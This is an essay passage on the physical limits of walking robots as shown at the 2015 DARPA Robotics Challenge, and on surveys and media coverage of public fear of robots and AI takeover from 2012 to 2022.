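
The picture of a Terminator losing its footing on a heap of skulls has sound physics behind it. A body standing on legs is an inverted pendulum, like a broom balanced upright on a palm. For small leans its motion follows the equation

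ẍ = (g/h) · x

where *x* is the horizontal distance between the centre of mass and the point where the feet press on the ground, ẍ is the acceleration of that distance, *h* is the height of the centre of mass, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The further the body leans, the faster it accelerates away from upright. An uncorrected lean therefore soon grows exponentially, by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) in every interval of √(*h*/*g*). With the centre of mass 0.9 m up, the interval is √(0.9/9.81), or about 0.3 seconds. A robot that starts at rest with its weight 1 cm off, and does nothing about it, is about 14 cm off after one second. After a second and a half the formula gives 70 cm, and the robot is on its way to the floor.

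To stay upright, a robot can shift the pressure under its feet, take a step, or hold on to something. Engineers work out which of these it needs from the capture point, the spot where the robot would have to press on the ground to come to rest. This point is at *x* + *v*√(*h*/*g*), where *v* is the speed of the centre of mass. At a walking speed of 0.4 metres per second, it is 12 cm ahead of the centre of mass. The ankles can stop the robot while the capture point is inside the area that the feet cover, but once it moves outside, the robot has to step or grab something.

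*No Falls, No Resets* describes how Atkeson, Babu and colleagues used the capture point on Atlas, a Boston Dynamics humanoid robot. They entered it in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster robots that the Pentagon's research agency ran from 2012 to 2015. Their software also estimated any outside force on the robot and shifted the capture point to allow for it. When the corrected point came too near the edge of the feet, the software froze the robot and left the next move to a person. In one run, the robot's right forearm failed while holding a drill. The loose arm wedged the drill into a wall and pushed the robot backwards, but the software stopped it in time and the operators recovered it.

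The robots could react quickly enough that speed was not their main difficulty. In the simulated first round of the contest, another team's control program exchanged data with its virtual robot 1,000 times a second, which allows about 300 corrections in 0.3 seconds. But those corrections depend on accurate information about the ground and the robot's own joints, and an ankle at the end of its range can't carry them out. People can walk over rubble even though they have nearly the same time constant as a robot of their height. The equation therefore explains why walking is hard for a machine, but it doesn't imply that machines will never manage it.

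### Power

Atlas also shows how quickly a legged robot could drain its battery. DARPA (2015) announced that the 2015 version weighed 156.5 kg and carried a 3.7 kilowatt-hour battery, enough in principle for an hour of walking, standing and using tools. Running for an hour would use an average of 3,700 watts. *Atlas unplugged*, an article from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, whose team used the robot, puts the battery life at only about 45 minutes, which implies an average of about 4,900 watts.

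An adult who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day takes in about 2.9 kilowatt-hours, less than Atlas needed for an hour's work. At that rate, Atlas would need 29.6 kilowatt-hours for an eight-hour shift. Assuming 150 watt-hours per kilogram, a reasonable figure for the time, the battery would weigh nearly 200 kg, more than the whole robot, and Atlas would need still more power to carry it.

A battery life of an hour would have severely limited an army of robots crossing a continent on foot in 2015. It did not affect a factory arm plugged into the mains, and it had little relevance to a drone with a full tank of fuel. A machine that starts close to its target can also do a great deal of harm in an hour.

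### Hands, eyes and Moravec's paradox

A robot that stays upright and charged still has to find a door handle and turn it. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) explains that the flexibility people expect of a robotic hand also makes it fragile. The institute's team broke so many hands that it gave its Atlas robot a simple hook as an alternative. The robot's laser scanner, which measures distances by bouncing light off objects, also made errors. Around the rim of a valve, it produced false points trailing back to the wall behind, so the operator could not easily tell how thick the valve was.

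Small differences were enough to upset a routine that had worked during practice. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected examples from several teams. One robot had trouble because the drill bit at the contest was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another misjudged the level of the ground by 4 cm and fell. The forearm motors on the authors' own Atlas overheated and shut down, and both forearms rarely worked at the same time. Some part of that robot failed every few hours, or every few days at best.

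Computers had by then been beating people at chess for years, which makes robots' trouble with doors look odd. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it is fairly easy to make machines match adults at reasoning tests or board games, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He explained this by evolution. Animals have been evolving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move without effort and don't notice how complicated these abilities are. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are not very good at it and find it hard.

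*System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse*, a 2015 essay in *Scientific American*, applies the same idea to fear of AI without naming Moravec. People see a machine do something they find hard and assume that it can also do what they find easy. Multiplying 82 by 17 in one's head is difficult for a person, but trivial for a computer. Walking through a door is easy for people and difficult for robots, so the essay advises anyone fleeing a crazed robot to go into a room and shut the door.

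The advice was good in 2015, but the same reasoning also works against the fragility argument. If a machine's skill at arithmetic is weak evidence that it can open doors, then its trouble with doors is equally weak evidence of what it can do at a keyboard. The paradox describes which abilities machines acquired late, but it is a poor guide to which abilities a takeover would need.

The essay's second argument, taken from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, is that computers have become far more powerful but hardly more reliable in forty years, so a conquered humanity would only need to wait for the next crash. Waiting would work only if all the machines crashed together and stayed down. Organisations keep important services running on unreliable computers by having spare machines take over from those that fail.

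### The DARPA finals

The DARPA Robotics Challenge gave the fragility argument its most famous evidence. DARPA announced the contest in 2012, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, to encourage the development of robots that could work where rescuers can't safely go. At the trials in 2013, robots had safety ropes, power cords and up to 30 minutes for each task. DARPA expected them to be about as competent as a two-year-old child by the finals, according to Vision Systems Design's *Google's Schaft humanoid robot wins DARPA Robotics Challenge*.

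The finals took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. Krotkov and colleagues (2018), in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, the official account, list eight tasks:

1. Drive a utility vehicle.
2. Get out of it.
3. Open a door and go through.
4. Turn a valve.
5. Cut a hole in a wall.
6. Do a surprise task, which was a switch on one day and a plug on the other.
7. Cross rubble or clear a way through debris.
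8. Climb a short flight of stairs.

Each task was worth one point. Every team had two attempts, one each day, with an hour for the whole course. The robots carried their own power and had no rope to catch them. DARPA degraded the radio link to the operators, who sat out of sight, so that the robots would have to do more for themselves.

Reports differ on the number of teams. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* gives the clearest count, with 25 teams qualifying and 23 competing. TRACLabs (2016), one of the entrants, also reported that it finished ninth of 23. Nineteen teams scored at least one point, and ten scored more than half of the available points.

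Team KAIST of South Korea won the $2 million first prize by finishing all eight tasks in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. The table gives the top eight results from Scientific American's *Korean Robot Takes Home $2M Prize in DARPA Challenge*. The last column uses the classification by Atkeson and colleagues.

| Team | Points | Time (min:s) | Wheels or tracks as well as limbs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 8 | 44:28 | Yes |
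| IHMC | 8 | 50:26 | No |
| Tartan Rescue | 8 | 55:15 | Yes |
| NimbRo Rescue | 7 | 34:00 | Yes |
| RoboSimian | 7 | 47:59 | Yes |
| MIT | 7 | 50:25 | No |
| WPI-CMU | 7 | 56:06 | No |
| DRC-Hubo @ UNLV | 6 | 57:41 | Yes |

Four of the top five robots could roll. KAIST's humanoid knelt on wheels at its knees wherever the floor was flat. Robots that rolled could still fall. CHIMP, Tartan Rescue's 443-pound tracked robot, was supposed to be unable to fall over, but it toppled in the doorway when the floor's slope changed by two or three degrees while its arms were still stretched out in front.

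CHIMP was also the only robot that got up without help after falling. When others fell, people hoisted them upright with cables and gantries, and the team took a ten-minute penalty. One humanoid left a pool of oil on the ground, and another lost its head. Popular Science's *Twilight of the Bipeds* describes an Atlas from Hong Kong that fell in the first minutes of its first run, so quickly that few spectators noticed, and later staggered sideways and fell again as the crowd groaned.

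### Why the robots fell

Several teams explained their falls in detail, and many involved human error. MIT's Atlas first fell because nobody had switched off the program that controlled its foot on the accelerator. As the robot prepared to get out of the car, it pitched face first onto the asphalt and broke its right arm. The team then used the left arm for nearly everything and still scored seven points. On the second day, after eight hours of repairs, the robot fell again because of a bug in how the software handled angles.

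IHMC's Atlas also fell twice on the first day. On the cinder blocks, it took a long step down without the settings the team used for such steps, reached the limit of its ankle and fell backwards. When it fell on the stairs, the team was hurrying, the climbing program had a bug, and the earlier fall had probably left the robot swaying. The team corrected these problems overnight, went more slowly, and finished all eight tasks the next day.

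In practice runs, IHMC's robot had succeeded at each task in more than 80% of attempts. If a robot has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of eight tasks, and failures are independent, it will complete all eight in only about 17% of runs (0.8⁸). To finish nine runs in ten, it would need a success rate of nearly 99% on every task. An uprising would involve a much longer chain of tasks than a one-hour course, and this is probably the best engineering argument that robots are too fragile to be a threat. The argument is weaker where a machine can try again after a failure or be replaced by another.

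The main analysis of the finals draws on reports that teams volunteered. Atkeson and colleagues found that each of the top six teams had made a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. They had entered the contest thinking the robots were the problem, but came to believe it was the operators. They found no falls caused by moving too fast, and wind and collisions explained little. The robots mostly pushed or pulled themselves over, for example by leaning too hard on a tool. Three teams had bugs that extensive testing in replicas of the course had failed to reveal.

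They were also startled that no robot used the handrail on the stairs or put a hand on a wall to steady itself. "Even drunk people are smart enough to use nearby supports," they wrote. Touching more things makes a robot steadier, but its movements become harder to compute because the equations change with every new contact. The teams had therefore programmed their robots to avoid extra contact. After a fall, Atlas could not reliably get up because it was top-heavy and its arms were too weak.

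These authors belonged to the WPI-CMU team and recommend its cautious approach, and a team may report its rivals' errors more readily than the strengths of their methods. But the team's own results support the recommendation. Its robot was the only one to attempt every task on both days without a fall or human rescue, and it scored 14 points out of 16. Boston Engineering (2022), reporting on a separate study of the operators, also linked success to training, technique, and simulating a movement before the robot carried it out.

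The robots' reliance on operators complicates any conclusion about an uprising drawn from their falls. None of the robots was fully autonomous. People usually picked out objects for them and stood ready to correct their footsteps, and Atkeson and colleagues attribute the good performances, as well as many of the bad ones, to the operators. A rebellious robot would avoid operators' mistakes but lose their help with tasks such as finding a door handle, and the evidence from 2015 suggests that it would have done worse alone.

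### What people took from the falls

Most people who heard of the contest saw mostly the falls. A compilation of them by the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* drew 1.4 million views in its first month, ten times as many as DARPA's own video of robots tumbling. In *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, Knight (2015) described advanced rescue robots foiled by a doorknob. The Scientific American essay on system crashes told worried readers to watch the footage immediately. It exaggerated in claiming that all but three teams failed to get out of the car. Besides the three teams that completed every task, WPI-CMU and MIT (on its second run) also got out.

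Spectators in the stadium reacted more warmly. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest for DARPA, said that although some of the robots looked like the Terminator, spectators fell in love with them, cheering when they succeeded and feeling sorry for them when they failed. People who spend a weekend at a robot contest aren't typical of the public, but their response suggests that a robot that can barely open a door doesn't frighten people just because it looks menacing.

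Roboticists disagreed about what the falls meant. Erik Sofge, in Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, judged the contest a failure by its own standards. DARPA had originally spoken of robots climbing ladders and breaking through concrete walls. In the finals, they had to climb four stairs and cut a small hole in a panel instead, and the winner took 45 minutes to complete tasks that Sofge thought his kindergarten-age daughter could do in ten. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* responded to the mockery by arguing that the robots had come very far since 2013, when ropes kept them from hitting the ground. Both were right, because Sofge was comparing the robots with people, while Robohub was comparing them with earlier robots.

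The second comparison matters more to the fragility argument, and Sofge himself gave the best example of it. In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles over 150 miles of the Mojave desert. Every entrant failed, and the most successful got about seven and a half miles before it hit a boulder. A year later five vehicles finished a course that was in some respects harder, and in 2007 driverless cars were obeying traffic laws in a mock city. The 2004 race was therefore a poor forecast of what driverless vehicles could do even two years later. Walking robots have improved more slowly, though they have also improved a great deal since Pomona.

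## What surveys found about fear of robots and AI, 2012 to 2022

In March 2012, five months before Munroe published his essay on the robot apocalypse, interviewers across the European Union asked nearly 27,000 people what they thought of robots. Most liked them. Surveys of new samples in December 2014 and March 2017 each found slightly less favourable views than the one before. The film of robots falling over at the DARPA finals came out in the middle of this period, but any positive effect it had on European opinion was too small to stop the decline.

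### Europe cools towards robots

In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel combined three waves of Eurobarometer, the EU's regular series of opinion surveys, for a total of 80,396 face-to-face interviews from random samples in 27 countries. Interviewers first described a robot as a machine that helps people with everyday tasks without constant guidance, such as a co-worker on the factory floor, a cleaner or a rescuer. They then asked how positive people's view of robots was, whether robots are good for society because they help people, and whether robots are necessary for jobs that are too hard or dangerous for humans. Gnambs and Appel added up the three answers to get a score from 0 to 9.

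The description and two of the three questions present robots as helpers, and none of them mentions a threat. The score therefore measures how welcome robots were, and a person could rate robots highly while still worrying about a distant takeover. In other questions, people rated how comfortable they would be with robots in particular jobs, also from 0 to 9.

| Average score, 0 to 9 | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
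|---|---|---|---|
| General view of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| A robot assisting you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| A robot operating on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| A robot caring for elderly people | not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

The general score fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. If we picked one person at random from 2012 and another from the end of the period, the person from 2012 would have the more favourable view about 56 times in 100. The shift is modest, but Gnambs and Appel point out that deliberate attempts to change people's attitudes often have no larger effect.

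Comfort with robots in the workplace fell most sharply, almost entirely after 2014, when the average dropped into the uncomfortable half of the scale. Over the same years, people became slightly more comfortable with robot surgeons and driverless cars. A general fear of machines would probably have lowered those scores too, so the pattern looks more like worry about jobs. Gnambs and Appel suspected that news coverage of automation was a cause, but they had no data on what their respondents had read.

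The percentages that journalists quote show the same decline. *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (Robohub, 2016) reports that 70% had a positive view in 2012 and 64% in 2014. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports 61% for 2017, but as a view of "AI and robots", whereas Gnambs and Appel print a question about robots alone. If the 2017 interviewers did add AI to the question, some of the fall may come from the wording, though an American experiment suggests the effect would be small. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) randomly assigned people to be asked whether AI, robots, or both require careful management, and the answers hardly differed. Overall, 82% agreed, compared with 88% of Europeans in 2017.

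Men, people with more education and people in white-collar jobs viewed robots more favourably than others did. A person's age made almost no difference, but countries with older populations were more favourable, perhaps because they had too few people to care for the elderly. Denmark had one of the highest averages in 2017 (6.80) and Greece one of the lowest (4.95). Opinion fell more steeply in Sweden and Denmark, where it had been favourable at first, than in Italy or Portugal, where it hardly changed.

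### How many Americans were afraid

In May 2015, a month before the DARPA finals, a probability sample of 1,541 adults told the Chapman Survey of American Fears how afraid they were of a long list of things, on a scale from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid). Four items concerned machines: robots that decide and act for themselves, robots taking over people's jobs, artificial intelligence in general, and people relying on AI to get work done. According to *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020), Liang and Lee combined these four into a measure of "fear of autonomous robots and artificial intelligence" and concluded that about a quarter of Americans had a heightened level of it.

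The quarter comes from a statistical procedure that sorts people with similar answers into groups. It classed 44% of respondents as not afraid, 30% as slightly afraid, 16.5% as afraid and 9.5% as very afraid. The last two groups make up the 26%. The average score for all respondents was 1.93, just below "slightly afraid".

A different definition of fear produced a higher figure from the same 1,541 people. The sociologist Paul McClure counted as "technophobes" those who feared robots, AI and new technology that they did not understand, and Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their* (2017) reported that more than a third of the sample met this definition. These people feared automation that could eliminate jobs more than they feared romantic rejection, public speaking or police brutality. Fear comes in degrees, so whether the share of frightened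 Americans is a quarter or more than a third depends on where the researcher draws the line.

Women, older people, and those with less education or income were somewhat more afraid, but these traits and employment status together explained under 3% of the variation in fear. How often people watched science fiction explained another 0.4%, but that question also covered fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies, so it was an imprecise measure of exposure to killer robots. Other fears were better predictors. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.36 with fear of drones, 0.25 with fear of loneliness and 0.23 with fear of unemployment. Some people may be more fearful in general, although McClure denied that his technophobes were just generally fearful.

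Kieslich and colleagues object that the four items are about different things. One is about the labour market, another doesn't specify what the AI does, and two are about robots and two about AI, so a total score can't show what a person is afraid of. In the Chapman data, people who feared one item usually feared the other three. They may have had a single fear of clever machines, or they may just never have had reason to tell the items apart.

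### The 12% who expected the worst

Zhang and Dafoe, who worked at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, conducted the decade's most detailed American survey on advanced AI. YouGov questioned 2,000 adult volunteers for them in June 2018. The questions about the distant future concerned "high-level machine intelligence". The Center's *High-level machine intelligence* defines this as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human does today. Respondents were asked to suppose that it "could be developed one day" and to say how positive or negative its overall impact on humanity would be in the long run.

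AI Impacts, a research group that keeps a list of such surveys, gives the full breakdown:

- extremely good: 5%
- on balance good: 21%
- neutral: 21%
- on balance bad: 22%
- extremely bad, possibly human extinction: 12%
- don't know: 18%

In total, 34% of respondents chose one of the two bad outcomes. The worse one, chosen by 12%, was worded "possibly human extinction", so someone who expected permanent mass unemployment or a dictatorship could have chosen it too. Careless answers may also have inflated the 12%, as there were signs of carelessness elsewhere in the survey. When Zhang and Dafoe asked some respondents which items on a list used robotics, only 68% ticked industrial robots, and those who had completed the questionnaire unusually quickly or slowly were more likely to tick nothing.

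AI researchers had answered a similar question in 2016. On average they gave a 9% probability to an extremely bad outcome, including possible extinction, and 27% to an extremely good one. The 9% is an average of probabilities, while the 12% is the share of people who picked that outcome when they could pick only one. To compare the two groups, Zhang and Dafoe put both on a scale from −2 to 2. The public scored slightly below neutral, at −0.17, and the researchers slightly above, at 0.08.

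Even so, AI did not worry Americans much compared with other dangers. At the start of the survey, each person rated five of 15 global risks for how likely they were within ten years and how bad they would be. Respondents rated harmful consequences of AI among the less likely and less severe risks, well below cyber attacks and natural disasters. Yet the median respondent gave advanced AI a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. People may have expected the harm to come later than the machines. They may also have paid little attention to the numbers, since their average answers implied that about eight of the 15 disasters would strike within a decade.

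News sites made the result sound more dramatic. ECN's *How Do Americans Feel About Impending AI Apocalypse* (2019) said that 34% expected harm "while 12 percent took it even further", which sounds as if the 12% were in addition to the 34%, for a total of 46%. Statista's *Attitudes of Americans Towards AI* opened by saying that "one day, robots will take over". The survey question had mentioned neither robots nor a takeover. It allowed for both good and bad outcomes, and a quarter of the respondents expected a good one.

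### Polls made for publicity

Zhang and Dafoe published their questions, so readers could check the press coverage against them. Polls that companies commission for publicity often can't be checked this way. One example is a OnePoll survey of 2,000 people in Britain, which marked the launch of *Almost Human*, a television drama about an android policeman. The Irish Examiner's *One in three ‘fear rise of the machines’* reported that more than one in three Britons feared the rise of the machines would threaten the human race, but it didn't print the question or say how OnePoll had chosen the 2,000. The poll seems to have been lighthearted, as it also found that 10% expected police like RoboCop within ten years and that 11% would like a robot child.

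SQS, an IT company, made its survey question public. According to IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?*, SQS reminded 2,000 British adults that films and TV series show intelligent robots that "malfunction and kill humans", then asked how far away they felt "we are from the technology depicted in the films". Although the question asked how far away the technology was, the answers were reported as degrees of likelihood, with 45% for likely and 17% for very likely. IBTimes UK added these together for the headline that 62% of Britons believed killer robots would become reality. The wording introduced the idea of killer robots before asking about them. It also described machines that malfunction, and someone can think a fatal malfunction likely without expecting a revolt. SQS made its money from software testing, so it could benefit from alarm about faulty robots.

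In 2017, the investment firm Deepwater published a "Robot Fear Index" of 30.9 out of 100, based on a publicity poll of just over 500 American consumers. The poll asked about things such as their use of robots at home and their comfort with self-driving cars. The number looks scientific but measures very little, since people who don't use robots at home are not necessarily afraid of them.

In March 2016 the British Science Association, a charity, announced that 36% of the British public believed AI to be a threat to the long-term survival of humanity, and that 60% expected robots and AI to lead to fewer jobs within ten years. Michael Szollosy, writing about the survey for Robohub, noted that the association had not linked to the full results. He compared the 36% with the 64% of Europeans who had viewed robots positively in 2014, and remarked that the two figures together just about accounted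 for everyone. He conceded that such comparisons were "very rough", but these figures can't be added at all, because they come from different populations, years and questions, and one person could hold both opinions. In the association's own poll, 45% wanted robots to fly unmanned military aircraft, which would be surprising if more than a third of the public were seriously worried about extinction.

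OnePoll, the British Science Association, and Zhang and Dafoe all arrived at about a third, but they measured different things. The two British polls were about a threat to the human race. The American third consists of everyone who expected advanced AI to do more harm than good, and most of them chose a milder bad answer when Zhang and Dafoe offered it alongside extinction. This is not a clean test because the countries differ, but it suggests that when a question offers only "threat to humanity" or "no threat", many people with a smaller worry will choose the first.

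### Does Japan love robots?

Journalists often say that the Japanese love robots while Westerners fear them. *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots* (Javaheri, Moghadamnejad and colleagues, 2019) repeats a scholarly version of this claim in its review of earlier research, saying that people in Western cultures, unlike the Japanese, think robots will challenge what is special about human beings. It also cites a comparison in which Koreans and Japanese were more willing than Spaniards to buy a tutoring robot. This is evidence about willingness to buy rather than fear, and the Koreans and Japanese also expected more of the robot.

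Studies that compared attitudes directly did not find this contrast. In the 2000s, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave people in seven countries the same questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. The Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were less positive than their reputation suggested. In 2009 Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university and found similar attitudes, although the Japanese had far more experience with robots. Gnambs and Appel reviewed this work and found no conclusive support for the belief that the Japanese have a special love of robots. They also mention a later study in which Australians were more positive than Japanese participants. All these samples were small or unusual. Bartneck, for instance, recruited many participants through online communities for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The studies therefore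 cast doubt on a sweeping claim about national character but are too weak to rank countries.

Attitudes also varied widely within the West, both between countries and among people in the same country. The gap between Denmark and Greece in 2017 was more than four times as large as the fall in the European average over five years. Within Europe, the country a person lived in explained only about 5% of the differences in general attitude.

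A much bigger study, on attitudes to AI, included South Korea but not Japan. Kelley and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google, had the research firm Ipsos question 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Respondents who had heard of AI said whether it would be good or bad for society in the long term. All respondents described in their own words the feelings that AI brought to mind. Coders sorted these descriptions into groups, and a description could belong to more than one group.

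| Country | Mostly good for society | Mostly bad | Feelings: worrying | Feelings: exciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 18% | 14% | 31% | 17% |
| Canada | 20% | 15% | 33% | 14% |
| United States | 21% | 17% | 30% | 15% |
| France | 18% | 14% | 31% | 10% |
| South Korea | 23% | 8% | 14% | 6% |
| Brazil | 38% | 7% | 21% | 23% |
| India | 51% | 8% | 9% | 36% |
| Nigeria | 37% | 4% | 11% | 25% |

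South Koreans worried about half as much as Americans, which fits the popular story, but they were also the least excited. They tended to call AI useful or futuristic, and many mentioned home appliances. People in India, Nigeria and Brazil were the most excited, so the main divide ran between richer and poorer countries. Part of that divide may be an artefact, because online panels in poorer countries over-represent city dwellers, and Kelley and colleagues warn that Indian panellists are known for giving socially desirable answers. The 2019 World Risk Poll, which they cite, also found Asian countries more favourable to AI than Western ones. A survey would need good samples from Japan and several of its neighbours to show whether anything distinctively Japanese is involved.

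### What people had in mind

Surveys that asked about particular harms repeatedly found concern about jobs. Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017) surveyed 4,135 American adults in May 2017. *Many Americans Want Government To Moderate Use of Job-Killing Robots* (Darrow, 2017) reported that nearly three-quarters worried about what automation would do to jobs, and 85% favoured limiting robots to dangerous or unhealthy work. Yet 70% thought their own job was safe. In the eight countries that Kelley and colleagues studied, 53% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, 22% expected the opposite, and 52% expected to have less privacy.

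Some of Kelley's respondents wrote about losing control of AI, including an Australian who was "fearful of our future robot overlords". But the coders grouped "AI takes over" with job loss, surveillance and plain dislike, and they put mentions of Skynet or the Terminator under "futuristic". The 23% who gave a worried answer is therefore not a measure of how many feared a takeover.

A survey for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, found people more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than in predictive policing or medical diagnosis, according to Nextgov's *People Are Scared of Artificial Intelligence For All the Wrong Reasons* (2017). A wrong diagnosis can also kill, but people don't picture it as something a machine does to them. In a study described in IO+'s *Research in 11 countries*, people felt uncomfortable with robots that look and behave like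 humans and feared that robots would make society more unequal.

Kieslich and colleagues built their Threats of AI scale to separate worries that earlier surveys had combined. They divided what AI does into recognising, predicting, recommending and deciding by itself, and asked 891 people in Germany how threatening each function would be in medicine, hiring and lending. Respondents found medical AI less threatening overall than AI that screens applicants for jobs or loans. They saw little threat in a program that recognised an illness or recommended a treatment, but were more apprehensive about one that chose the treatment by itself. Handing over the decision bothered them, although the programs in these examples have no bodies. The scale does not cover extinction or revolt, so it measures everyday worries better than the fears shown in films.

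Kieslich and colleagues deliberately left robots out of their questions because the public so often confuses them with AI. In *Scary Robots*, a British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 85% of 1,078 people said they had heard of AI (reported in *Robots in the Danger Zone*, Robb, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020), but about a quarter equated it with robots. When Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans in 2018 which technologies use AI, 64% picked social robots, more than picked virtual assistants or driverless cars. Most did not think that Google Search, Google Translate or Netflix recommendations used AI, although all three did. People who answered questions about "AI" in these years may therefore have been thinking of a walking, talking robot they had never encountered, while using AI every day without recognising it.

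## Whether films and news pictures make people afraid

In May 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a dying researcher whose colleagues copy his mind into a computer, to warn newspaper readers that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a machine much cleverer than people might escape their control. In October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and in December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. The press reported such warnings well into 2015, often beside a picture of the Terminator, with its metal skull and red eyes.

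Researchers who took the warnings seriously disliked these pictures. Max Tegmark, a physicist and one of Hawking's co-authors, complained that articles with an evil-looking armed robot suggested the danger came from machines turning conscious or wicked. He was worried about competent software with the wrong goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another co-author, said in his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC that he had tried and failed to talk journalists out of using the Terminator to illustrate articles about autonomous weapons. He thought the image made people believe such weapons were science fiction.

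Researchers who thought the warnings were overblown objected that a picture of the Terminator in a newspaper makes a remote possibility look close. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Researchers with this view were guessing that the picture would scare readers with an imaginary danger, just as those who thought the danger was real were guessing that it would make readers laugh at it.

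The Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, studied portrayals of AI together. The Centre's *AI Narratives* explains that how people talk about a new technology can influence its development, its regulation and public opinion of it. Their report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), covers fiction and non-fiction in the English-speaking West, particularly Britain. Stephen Cave and his six co-authors saw in these stories "a tendency towards utopian or dystopian extremes", as quoted by Kelley and colleagues, and warned that inaccurate stories could distort research and regulation. The report drew its findings from workshop discussions, which are a sensible way to learn what specialists think of the portrayals but can't measure how the portrayals affect an audience.

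Better Images of AI, a project launched by several British organisations in 2021, tries to change the pictures used to illustrate AI. It offers free illustrations and asks editors to avoid humanoid robots, glowing brains, and robot fingers reaching for human ones in imitation of Michelangelo. Its main aim is accuracy. A picture of a humanoid robot misleads readers about a program that screens loan applications, even if the picture doesn't frighten them.

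The complaints about the Terminator contain three claims that need different evidence. The first is that films supply the picture people have in mind when they hear about AI. The second is that films make people more afraid of AI, and the third is that they make people less afraid, by leading them to dismiss a real risk as fiction. The first could be true even if films don't change how worried anyone is.

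### What the newspapers printed

Coverage of AI was mostly optimistic in the decades before ChatGPT. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated it on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and ticked the hopes and worries it expressed from a list.

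Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds became much more common after 2009. Within the coverage of AI, however, the share of articles that mentioned losing control of it more than tripled compared with the 1980s. This rise is based on only 231 mentions in the whole period. Fast and Horvitz counted a worry as present if even one of the three workers had ticked it. When they checked this rule on another worry, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the ticked paragraphs did not express it. Such mistakes make the share uncertain, but they would produce a false rise only if workers made them more often with recent articles.

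It is hard to tell from this study whether films contributed to the rise. The workers' category for loss of control included "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples, so films helped define what they were looking for. The newspaper's subject tags linked AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, well before the worry grew, yet the share of AI articles that discussed AI in fiction increased over time. The study also covered only text, so an upbeat article about self-driving cars would have counted as optimistic even if a picture of the Terminator was printed above it.

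Fast and Horvitz checked whether the trend was limited to one newspaper by training a program on the workers' answers and running it on every post about artificial intelligence on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015. Talk of losing control rose there too. Reddit users may have picked up the worry from the press, but they and the journalists may equally have been reacting to Musk and Hawking.

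News about robots was similar. Javaheri and colleagues used counts of positive and negative words to score nearly 17,000 items from Google News and Bing News, most of them from 2011 to 2018. They then grouped items with similar scores. On Bing, 74% of the items fell into a neutral group and the rest into two positive ones. Google News also had no negative group, while about 10% of Twitter posts fell into one. Word counts are crude, and a group's average can hide some alarming stories, but these results suggest that the press did not mainly spread fear of robots.

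News coverage of AI may have become more negative since ChatGPT was launched. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Sanguinetti and Palomo applied an index of AI anxiety to newspaper headlines from before and after the launch. They found more coverage and a more negative tone after the launch.

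### Where people get their picture of AI

Most people in countries where Hollywood films are shown have seen a killer robot on screen. In a 2016 CBS News poll that Kelley and colleagues cite, only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey they mention, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, though that figure does not separate films from social media posts.

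The best evidence that people get their picture of a machine takeover from films comes from interviews. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none studying science or engineering. They held half the interviews in 2021 and 2022, and half in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what future the student expected.

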